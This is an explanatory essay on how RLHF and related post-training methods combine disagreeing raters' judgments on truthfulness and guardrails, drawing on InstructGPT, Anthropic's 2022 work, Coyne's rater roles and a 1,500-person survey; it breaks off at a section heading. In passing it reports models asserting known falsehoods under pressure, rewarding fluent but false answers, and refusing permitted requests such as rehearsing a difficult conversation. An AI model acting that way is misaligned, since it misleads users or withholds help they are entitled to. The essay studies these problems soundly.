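# Building one aligned AI model from the preferences of people who disagree about truthfulness and guardrails

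## How judgments from many people become one model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind they preferred. Raters disagree with one another, as do users, about what makes an answer truthful and when a model should hold back. Whether one model can serve them all depends partly on how training combines the raters' judgments.

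A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering the user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on about his brother, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped. More fundamentally, post-training is needed to select among the many things a model could say. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. RLHF bases this selection on raters' choices.

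### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that later work follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote good answers, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts (whatever the user types in).

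Raters then compared the model's answers. Suppose the prompt is "Can I have a glass of wine while I'm taking ibuprofen?" Answer A explains that for most healthy adults one glass with a normal dose carries little risk, and lists the exceptions. Answer B only tells the person to ask a pharmacist. A rater reads both and picks one. In practice, OpenAI saved time by showing its raters four to nine answers at once and asking for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 such pairs per prompt.

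The choices become training data for a second program, the reward model. It starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer changed so that it puts out one number instead of text. The number stands for how good an answer is. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

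$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a preference of 50%. A preference of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 0.85, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A preference of 90% corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because only the gaps matter.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A, the best-fitting gap for that pair, taken alone, is 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters are wavering or 70 firmly want the direct answer and 30 firmly want the cautious one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared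 truth, as in the first case.

Some developers settle disagreements between raters before training the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation, meaning any rule that turns many people's judgments into one result, as a separate step. When several raters have judged the same pair of responses, a developer can pass on the percentage who preferred each response or only the majority's verdict. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer response A and the developer passes on only the verdict, the training data records a win for A without the 70–30 split.

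The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model receives fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and writes answers that no rater will read. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards odd text that happens to score well, in regions where the reward model has seen no comparisons and its numbers mean little. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. What the training maximises, on average, is

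$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the chance that the model now gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the chance before this step began, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

This expression has an exact ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales all the results by the same factor so that they add up to one. In the wine question, where the gap is 0.85, suppose the starting model gave A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours A by 7 to 3, just as the raters did. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours A by about 4,800 to 1, and users will practically never see the cautious answer that 30 raters in 100 preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that under a weak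 penalty, even a small gap in scores can move a great deal of probability.

The method worked very well by its own measure, since raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. This drop is small, but it was measured among contractors whom one company had hired for one job, a group very different from the public.

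### Other sources of feedback

RLHF in this form is no longer the only post-training method. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It directly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula and gives each answer an implicit score, which is how much more likely the answer has become than it was in the starting model.

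An AI can also judge answers in place of people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks whichever of two answers fits a given principle better. Lambert quotes "Is the answer truthful?" as an example of such a principle. The method is attractive partly because it is cheaper, since he estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. People can still disagree about who should write the principles and how a model should read them.

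Developers in 2025 and 2026 describe using a mixture of training methods. Lambert sorts them into imitation of good answers, training on preferences (from people, AI or both), and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this last method famous with its R1 model in January 2025, and it has taken a growing share of computing power since. Several laboratories now train specialist models first and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each learned from more than ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's practice only briefly, stating that post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution and that the company still engages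 crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

No program can check whether an answer about immigration is fair, or whether the reply about ibuprofen should have been more cautious. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant training signals for such material. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as that the answer names the main risks and does not ramble. An AI judge marks the answer on each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how these marks are then combined into a single number for training to maximise. A rubric makes the reasons for a judgment easier to inspect than a bare choice between answers does, but somebody must still decide which criteria to include and how much weight to give each, and the output is again one score per answer.

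### What the score should reward

Developers commonly sum up their goals as "helpful, honest and harmless", a phrase that Ouyang and colleagues took from earlier work by Amanda Askell and others. A helpful model does what the user wants, including what they meant but didn't say. An honest model does not fabricate information or mislead. A harmless model causes no physical, psychological or social harm. These goals can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

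Honesty is different from truthfulness and from avoiding hallucination. Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, so a model that repeats an error it absorbed from its training text is honest but untruthful. "Belief" here is a loose word for whatever a program has stored. Ouyang and colleagues could find no way to look inside the model and compare its answers with what it had stored, so they measured truthfulness instead. Hallucination usually means confident invention, such as describing a book or court case that never existed. Their paper uses the word more narrowly, for content that a model adds when it was supposed to stick to a supplied text, as in a summary. On such tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

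Current test results show the distinction between honesty and truthfulness. On honesty, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does worse under pressure than other recent Claude models, in that it more often follows instructions to assert something it "knows to be false" when the harm looks low. On truthfulness, when the model had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A developer could improve either honesty or truthfulness without changing the other.

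A rater sees two pieces of text but not the model's internal state, and often cannot check the facts in the time the job allows. The reward model therefore learns which answer the rater took to be true, on whatever grounds the rater found convincing.

Guardrails are limits that make a model refuse, soften or add warnings to some answers. Answer B to the wine question is a mild example, since it withholds a fact and sends the user to a pharmacist. Some users will find this responsible and others will find it patronising, even if they agree on the facts about ibuprofen. Developers can train such limits into the model through the ratings, or use separate programs that screen requests and block some of them.

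### Three things "one model" can mean

The phrase "a single aligned model" conflates a single score, a single set of weights (the parameters set in training), and a single answer.

The reward model gives each answer to a given prompt a single score, regardless of who is asking. The Bradley-Terry formula and the pooling of 70 raters with 30 both work at the level of these scores. A developer can also produce one model without them. Halpern and colleagues discuss a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on the pairwise preferences.

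With a single set of weights, everyone's questions go to the same trained program. This is largely a matter of cost and convenience, and people can still get different responses. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, blocks certain biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos will answer for users Anthropic has vetted.

Requiring the same answer for every user would be a far stronger demand, and ordinary chatbots do not meet it. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on both the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and the prompt can include the whole conversation so far. If someone mentions a stomach ulcer before asking about wine and ibuprofen, the model receives a different $x$, and the cautious answer may well score higher. Even identical prompts can produce different replies, because the model samples from the possible answers.

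A limit at one level therefore doesn't necessarily apply at the others. For example, a proof that no single score can fairly represent two groups of raters with opposed wishes would count against the usual reward model. It wouldn't rule out one set of weights that answers the two groups differently, provided the model could tell which group it was talking to. Training separate models doesn't necessarily avoid pooling, since a model built for one country or profession still learns from many raters, who may disagree among themselves.

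## What raters were told to judge

A reward model learns from raters' choices, which depend on the question the raters think they are answering. Someone comparing two answers about wine and ibuprofen might pick the one the company would want, the one that is medically correct, or the one they would like the public to see. Two papers from the spring of 2022, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, set the pattern for later work, though neither describes how its company trains models today. The two companies gave their raters noticeably different tasks, and both had problems with truthfulness.

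### OpenAI: judge as we would

Ouyang and colleagues said their own preferences helped shape InstructGPT, because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers on the flagging and ranking, and a score of six out of seven from the researchers on the writing. These cut-offs were flexible, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, also considering which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

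For the final evaluations, OpenAI defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise, and replying that the matter is "not totally clear" counts as a fault.

Raters had to weigh truthfulness against the other goals, and OpenAI gave them different priorities at different stages. When they made the choices used to train the reward model, helpfulness to the user came first. When they evaluated the finished model, truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks, because that was what the researchers "really care about". A less truthful answer could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

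OpenAI asked raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty, and the instruction seems to have backfired. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that raters had tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to favour them too.

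### Anthropic: judge for yourselves

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The team picked workers for the quality of their writing, guessing that people who held interesting conversations with the model would also be good at judging it. They banned a few workers for very poor work but removed nobody for disagreeing. When the team made its selection, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

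Workers did two tasks. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which training then treated as the worse one. Because the second task asked workers to pick out harmful replies, the training data had many examples of what to avoid and few of how to handle a dangerous request well, so a flat "I can't answer that" scored highly. The researchers had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it.

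Anthropic's team did not focus on truthfulness, because it expected other methods to teach it better. The team told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The detailed instructions were stricter and gave workers a fair amount of guidance on what "helpful" meant. In them, the team asked workers to check specific factual claims and included marked examples. Quoting an exact price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta was a "terrible response", because the model could not have had that information. Sensible advice on introducing a dog to a cat, with a suggestion to see a vet if serious problems arose, was a "great response".

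The weakness showed in a test the researchers wrote themselves. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance, and the other claims to have consulted a government website and gives a fluent account with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. It had trained only on answers written by models, so this human-written text may have been unusually likely to mislead it. Still, Bai and colleagues concluded from such cases that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough.

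### How often they agreed

A separate group of OpenAI raters, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, and the main group on 73%. The two groups may not have judged equally hard material, but these figures are no evidence that screening raters for agreement with the researchers made them agree more with each other.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. The team called this poor but suspected that the sample was unlucky. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this one measures agreement between raters and researchers. In both cases, choosing between two answers at random would give 50% agreement.

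Even a high agreement rate does not show where raters disagree. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 54%. OpenAI's training data could not show which pattern was closer to the truth, because most comparisons were rated by only one person to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated ratings would help identify the cases where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

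### Three reasons to listen to a rater

Whether low agreement among raters is a problem depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this clear, and he distinguishes three roles.

A rater can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule such a rater when they disagree. A rater can instead supply *evidence* the designers lack, about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a word offends. It is irrational for designers to ignore evidence without a reason. Finally, a rater can have *authority*, which means the judgment counts because of who gives it. A random sample of the public acts as a small legislature, and the designers have reason to follow its decisions even when they think those decisions are mistaken.

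Each role calls for a different design.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, and against other raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By whether raters converge | A single verdict is usually enough |
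| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Not by agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Not by agreement | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a common starting point |

Seventy raters preferred the direct answer about wine and 30 preferred the cautious one. How to interpret this split depends on the raters' role. If they were standing in for the designers, the 30 probably misread what the designers wanted. If the developer was measuring public opinion, the 70–30 split is the finding. If the raters were representatives, the 30 were outvoted, and someone has to justify the voting rule.

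The wording of the question should also change. Coyne suggests that asking raters what best fits company policy encourages them to extend the designers' judgment. Asking whether an answer is true, given what they know, prompts them to give evidence, while asking whether the system should be able to produce it at all prompts them to make a decision.

Raters can combine some roles. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the right verdict and because jurors are chosen at random. But a company cannot select raters for agreeing with it and then present them as independent representatives. Extending the designers' wishes also usually conflicts with providing evidence. The exception, which matters for truthfulness, is when the designers simply want the model to be right. Raters then extend the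 designers' wishes best by being right themselves, so the company should look for raters who are knowledgeable rather than raters who agree with its staff.

### What goes wrong when the roles blur

Coyne finds lapses in both InstructGPT and Anthropic's project. He sorts such problems into three kinds, which can overlap, and sees InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension and Anthropic's project mainly as a case of evidence.

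*Self-defeat* happens when parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer might ask raters to reflect community standards and then dismiss those who disagree with the designers. Coyne's real examples are milder. OpenAI wanted raters to reflect its own views, yet asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if it wanted knowledge it lacked. Anthropic relied on its workers' independent judgment, yet discussed hard cases with them on Slack, a workplace chat service. The marked examples in Anthropic's instructions are arguably a stronger case, because they settled some questions before workers rated anything.

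*Fragmentation* comes from instructions that leave the rater's role open. Coyne points to OpenAI's request that raters ensure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater may apply what they take to be company policy, another their own opinion and a third the standards of their community, and the reward model then learns from the mixture. The example is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a page of definitions and rules for trade-offs followed that request. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, though they may still have read the instructions differently. OpenAI also told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on personal preference.

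Coyne thinks this confusion may partly explain the low agreement rates common in the field. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, describes a wider range of interacting causes: the material (ambiguous text, for example), the task (unclear instructions or a poor interface) and the raters themselves (their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes).

*Misattribution* occurs when a developer's account of the process does not match its design. Coyne worries that a company could avoid accountability by keeping most of the control for itself, then defending a harmful answer by saying that it had trusted experts or deferred to representatives of the public. He calls this "responsibility laundering". Anthropic's remark about letting workers interpret the terms could count as a mild instance, although the company published the detailed instructions in the same paper, so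 readers can compare them.

### When two raters disagree about the truth

The difference between evidence and votes is sharp for truthfulness. If raters are giving evidence on whether a dose is safe, and one says yes and another says no, at least one of them is wrong, and combining raters' answers can help to find out which. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet implies that if raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right about 75% of the time with 11 raters and about 98% with 101.

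The theorem also works in reverse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, a majority of 101 raters will be wrong about 98% of the time. Hiring more such raters makes the result worse, so expertise should count on factual questions. Neither 2022 project selected raters for expertise. OpenAI chose them largely for their ability to spot sensitive content, though it generally told them to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. Anthropic chose its workers for the quality of their conversation.

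If the ratings are votes, raters in the minority made no error. They wanted a different policy and were outnumbered. Raters can decide by vote whether a chatbot should discuss drug doses with strangers, but their votes don't affect whether a dose is safe.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale according to how disagreement between raters should be treated. Tasks such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document are at one end, where disagreement is noise to be removed. Tasks that draw on a rater's background and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, are at the other end, and disagreement about them is information worth keeping. Tasks in the middle can be defined by clear guidelines but still leave room for reasonable disagreement.

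They also warn against forcing raters to agree. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, once classified television programmes by violence, using detailed rules designed to produce agreement. The raters did agree, but they put the comedy show *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Judging truthfulness can mean checking a plain fact, such as whether a web link works, or it can take much more interpretation, such as deciding whether an answer misleads. In Anthropic's project, a professional writer told a user that 16% of fracking sites had led to oil spills and other accidents, and the researchers thought the statistic "arguably a bit misleading". Another reader might have thought it the most useful fact in the answer. If truthfulness includes not misleading, two people can accept every sentence of a reply and still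 disagree about whether it was truthful.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections in which several people had rated each pair of answers. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the conflicts to work out the causes, allowing more than one cause for each. Mistakes in the answers, including invented facts, contributed to 14% of the sampled conflicts in the first collection and 24% in the second, while length contributed to 38% and 44%. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Still, most of the conflicts did not involve mistakes in the answers, though in a sizeable minority somebody had missed one, so a developer would be wrong to treat all disagreement as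 error or all of it as taste.

### Separate pipelines for truth and for limits

Coyne would replace the single overall judgment with ratings on separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining answers. Designers would mostly decide style, because the product is theirs. People with relevant knowledge would judge a medication dose. Community opinion would determine what counts as offensive, and a body with public authority would decide how a model handles political controversy.

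Partial versions already existed. Anthropic had collected its two sets of ratings separately. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), it trained its starting model on human ratings of helpfulness alone and used AI feedback for harmlessness. Coyne also cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings.

Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that one model can learn from two sets of ratings. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true, but a model trained on both learned to predict both. Larger models were also less sensitive to the balance between the two. Counting harmlessness ten times as heavily reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and only 1.5% for the largest. The researchers thought the models might be identifying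 the kind of conversation before scoring it accordingly.

That works when requests for help with an essay and with a bank robbery come in separate conversations. It works less well when a single answer raises both questions, as answers about truth and guardrails often do. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should state who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that there is a fact of the matter, but assigns the question to a body with public authority because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The two issues are easy to separate if the only options are a true statement and silence. Knowledgeable raters confirm who won, and representatives of the public decide whether the model should say so.

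But guardrails also soften answers. Suppose the representatives voted for a reply that called the result unclear. That reply would be untruthful by the standard OpenAI applied to the question about Hillary Clinton, and the vote would have overridden the evidence. A developer could forbid any guardrail that requires a misleading answer, but someone would then have to judge which hedges mislead, and both pipelines involve that judgment.

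Existing schemes already classify the same behaviour differently. OpenAI treated correcting a false premise as part of truthfulness. In one conflict that Zhang and colleagues examined, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other said that the premise was wrong. The researchers classed the pair as competing refusals, though the second reply makes a factual claim. At Anthropic, the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets each contained some of what the other was supposed to measure. A Slack message suggested that workers on the harmlessness task treat factual inaccuracy as harmful, and the helpfulness instructions asked for replies that encouraged people with sensitive questions to seek expert advice.

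Raters may also fail to judge each dimension separately. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgments of whether an answer was correct nearly matched their judgments of its overall quality. People may value correctness most, or liking an answer may make them more inclined to call it correct. In the second case, a separate truthfulness score would partly measure overall preference. Experts who check claims against sources would be less prone to this bias than people choosing between two replies.

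So the split looks workable for plain facts and refusals. It works least well for warnings, hedges and omissions, which is where the two answers about wine and ibuprofen differ. Separate ratings would still be more informative than a single choice, because a developer could see whether the 30 raters who preferred the cautious answer doubted the medical claim or accepted it and wanted the warning anyway.

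The developer would still have to combine the two sets of ratings. Suppose the direct answer about wine leads by one point on information and the cautious answer leads by half a point on safety. The direct answer wins if the two scores count equally, but the cautious answer wins if safety counts three times as much. The ratings don't determine which weights to use. Coyne concedes this, but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. He would ask of the weights, as of everything else, whether they should come from designers, evidence or the public.

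## What 1,500 people asked for in their own words

A choice between two answers doesn't reveal the rater's reasons. Researchers can learn these by asking people to say in their own words what they want from a model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 such replies in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and concluded that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". The survey alone doesn't establish that conclusion, but it is the most direct evidence available on what people mean when they ask for truth.

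### Who answered, and what they were answering

The replies come from PRISM, a dataset that links people's backgrounds and stated wishes to their ratings of 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English speakers between 22 November and 22 December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

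The team recruited about 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere it ran 33 smaller national studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar share. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leaned white, Western and educated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that it covers little of the Global South, with people from only one African country and two South American ones. Most participants knew something about language models, though only 7% reported using them every day.

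Before talking to any of the models, participants filled in a survey. One question asked them to imagine giving a language model a set of core principles, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should consistently show. It also asked them to name behaviour or content they didn't want, and to say how the model should adapt to different settings, such as professional assistance or storytelling. Replies averaged 40 words. Half the participants finished the survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes.

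### From sentences to counts

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale needed a list of values to count what people had asked for. One researcher read all the replies and labelled 400 of them without preset categories. The pair then tried having a language model build the list, but its categories became too broad or repetitive as it read more. They settled on ValueCompass, an existing list that draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. To adapt it, they added codes for human-like behaviour and for seeking a relationship with the user. They changed "social order" into a code for guardrails, and "influential" into one for whether the model should take sides or stay neutral.

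One person coded all 1,500 replies. For each value, they marked a reply 1 if the respondent wanted it, −1 if the respondent wanted the opposite, and 0 if the mention was mixed or unclear, and they left the value blank if the respondent didn't mention it. A language model also coded all the replies as a check, and a second person coded a tenth of them. The table gives the first coder's counts for the values that matter most here.

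| Value | For | Mixed | Against | For, as a share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| Kindness and friendliness | 348 | 8 | 6 | 23% |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 | 22% |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 291 | 0 | 1 | 19% |
| Weighing evidence carefully | 276 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Adapting to the user or setting | 183 | 3 | 17 | 12% |
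| Understanding different perspectives | 155 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Honesty | 140 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 9% |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | 7% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 | 1% |

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, and no other value was requested by as many as a quarter of the participants. The most common objection, raised by 18%, was to a model that influences people's opinions.

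The coders agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both coders assigned codes at random in the same proportions as before. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The two people's weighted average over all the codes was 0.49. Agreement between a person and the language model was 0.55 on the same replies and 0.51 on the full set.

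How often two coders agree at a kappa of 0.49 depends on how common the value is. If each coder finds a value in half the replies, roughly as with truthfulness, they agree on about 75% of replies. If each finds it in 11%, as with guardrails, they agree on 90%, but mostly because neither finds the value. Of the replies that one coder marks, the other marks only about 55%. The kappa for guardrails may be higher or lower than the 0.49 average, but the count of 162 people who mentioned guardrails still depends a good deal on who coded the replies.

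The first coder had also seen the language model's marks before making her own full pass, and she noticed that this made her readier to mark requests for obedience. The second coder never saw those marks, so the agreement between the two people is a more independent check than the first coder's agreement with the model. The model marked more values overall, but nine of its ten most frequent values were also in the first coder's top ten. Kirk and colleagues analyzed the same replies and also found factuality among the main themes, along with professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. It seems safe to say that truthfulness came first, but the smaller numbers are less precise.

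### What people meant by truth

Most of the 729 people who asked for truthfulness did not define it. They wrote that the model should be "factual", "correct" or "accurate", sometimes adding that it should be neutral or unbiased. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that, taken literally, these requests cover only individual, verifiable facts. They give no guidance on theories, interpretations or opinions, which people presumably also want to discuss.

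Participants who said more wanted different things. Some wanted the model to "look at all available facts" or hear from "all sides" and then let users make up their own minds. A few of them had political concerns, including one who wanted impartiality because of "the strong influence that powerful countries with big economies have".

Others cared about where a claim came from and asked the model to "use only reliable sources" or "always cite its sources". One wanted facts that were preferably "the consensus of groups of experts". These requests rely on trust in institutions and their reputations. A smaller group mentioned science, or procedures such as peer review and fact-checking, which base trust in a claim on whether it has passed a check.

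A participant can also ask for both sources and all sides. One called it "imperative that multiple worldviews are represented with equal weight", which would be hard to follow on a question where experts overwhelmingly agree.

Many people also wanted the model to admit what it didn't know. "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up," one wrote. Another asked it to say when something was controversial or only an opinion. These requests are compatible with any of the others, since a model can be open about its uncertainty whether it relies on experts or surveys every side.

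Some participants wanted the model to share knowledge even if it was unpopular, or to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see a possible conflict with the other views, because unpopular claims include both expert findings and fringe opinions that are rejected for good reasons. These participants often didn't make clear which content they feared losing.

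The paper describes the groups as "some", "a few" or "smaller" and gives no counts, which is a serious gap. A reader can't tell whether 10 people or 100 asked for unpopular truths. The quotations show that each view exists in the sample, but not that the six meanings of truthfulness are equally common, as listing them together might suggest.

The codebook defines truthfulness as relying on "accurate, verifiable facts", which is closer to some of these views than to others. Requests to admit uncertainty also went under "weighing evidence carefully" and "being easy to understand", while honesty and presenting several viewpoints each had a separate code. One person could receive several of these codes. The 49% therefore doesn't include everyone who cared about truth in some form, and finding that larger number would require going back to the individual replies.

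### Guardrails, and sounding human

Participants disagreed about guardrails. About 11% brought them up, and of those, 65% were in favour, 11% had mixed feelings and 23% were against. Supporters mostly wanted to prevent harm. Opponents described the models' answers as "watered down", called the limits "censorship" and wanted the truth even if "it hurts". One said that "supposed 'hate speech'" should be allowed.

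The people with mixed feelings are perhaps the most informative, because they had often run into a limit that didn't fit their case. Some had seen a model flag their fiction. Others wanted to "tailor how restrictive AI is" or click past a warning. One participant said a frank book about suicide had eased their own suicidal thoughts. They were frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and called such refusals "concerntrolling".

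People were more evenly split on human-like behaviour. It came up in 15% of replies, and of those who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 10% were mixed and 33% rejected it. Some supporters disliked robotic prose. Others wanted emotional support, and one suggested that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wrote that a model "should not sound human", found the idea "very creepy" or feared that it would replace human relationships.

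Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put a number on these divisions. Their controversy score takes the smaller of the counts for and against a value and divides it by all the mentions:

$$\text{controversy} = \frac{\min(n^+, n^-)}{n}$$

The highest possible score is 0.5, which means opinion is evenly split. Human-like behaviour scores 76/229, or about 0.33, and guardrails score 38/162, or about 0.23. Influencing opinions scores 12/282, or about 0.04, because nearly everyone who mentioned it was against it. Truthfulness scores 0 because nobody asked for an untruthful model.

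The score counts both a participant who wants expert consensus and one who wants the views that experts reject as "for" truthfulness, so the zero hides their disagreement. Similarly, on influence, participants agreed that the model should be unbiased, but some feared a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others a "woke/liberal" one. Correcting the bias that one group complained of might well make the model look more biased to the other.

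The score also depends on how finely the codebook divides requests. Keeping people safe has its own code, and 319 participants asked for it. Their requests ranged from "Don't help terrorists" to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which five people mentioned. Many of these requests would require a guardrail, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that people supported guardrails for much the same reasons. Merging the two codes would cut the score from 0.23 to 0.12 or lower. The separate codes are defensible because wanting safety isn't quite the same as wanting refusals, but they partly explain why people seem almost evenly split over guardrails.

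Only 38 people, or 2.5% of the sample, rejected guardrails outright (the text of the paper gives 4%, which fits the counts only if it includes people with mixed feelings). The question may have lowered this number, because it invited people to list content they didn't want to see but not limits they would like to remove.

### "By default" and "if requested"

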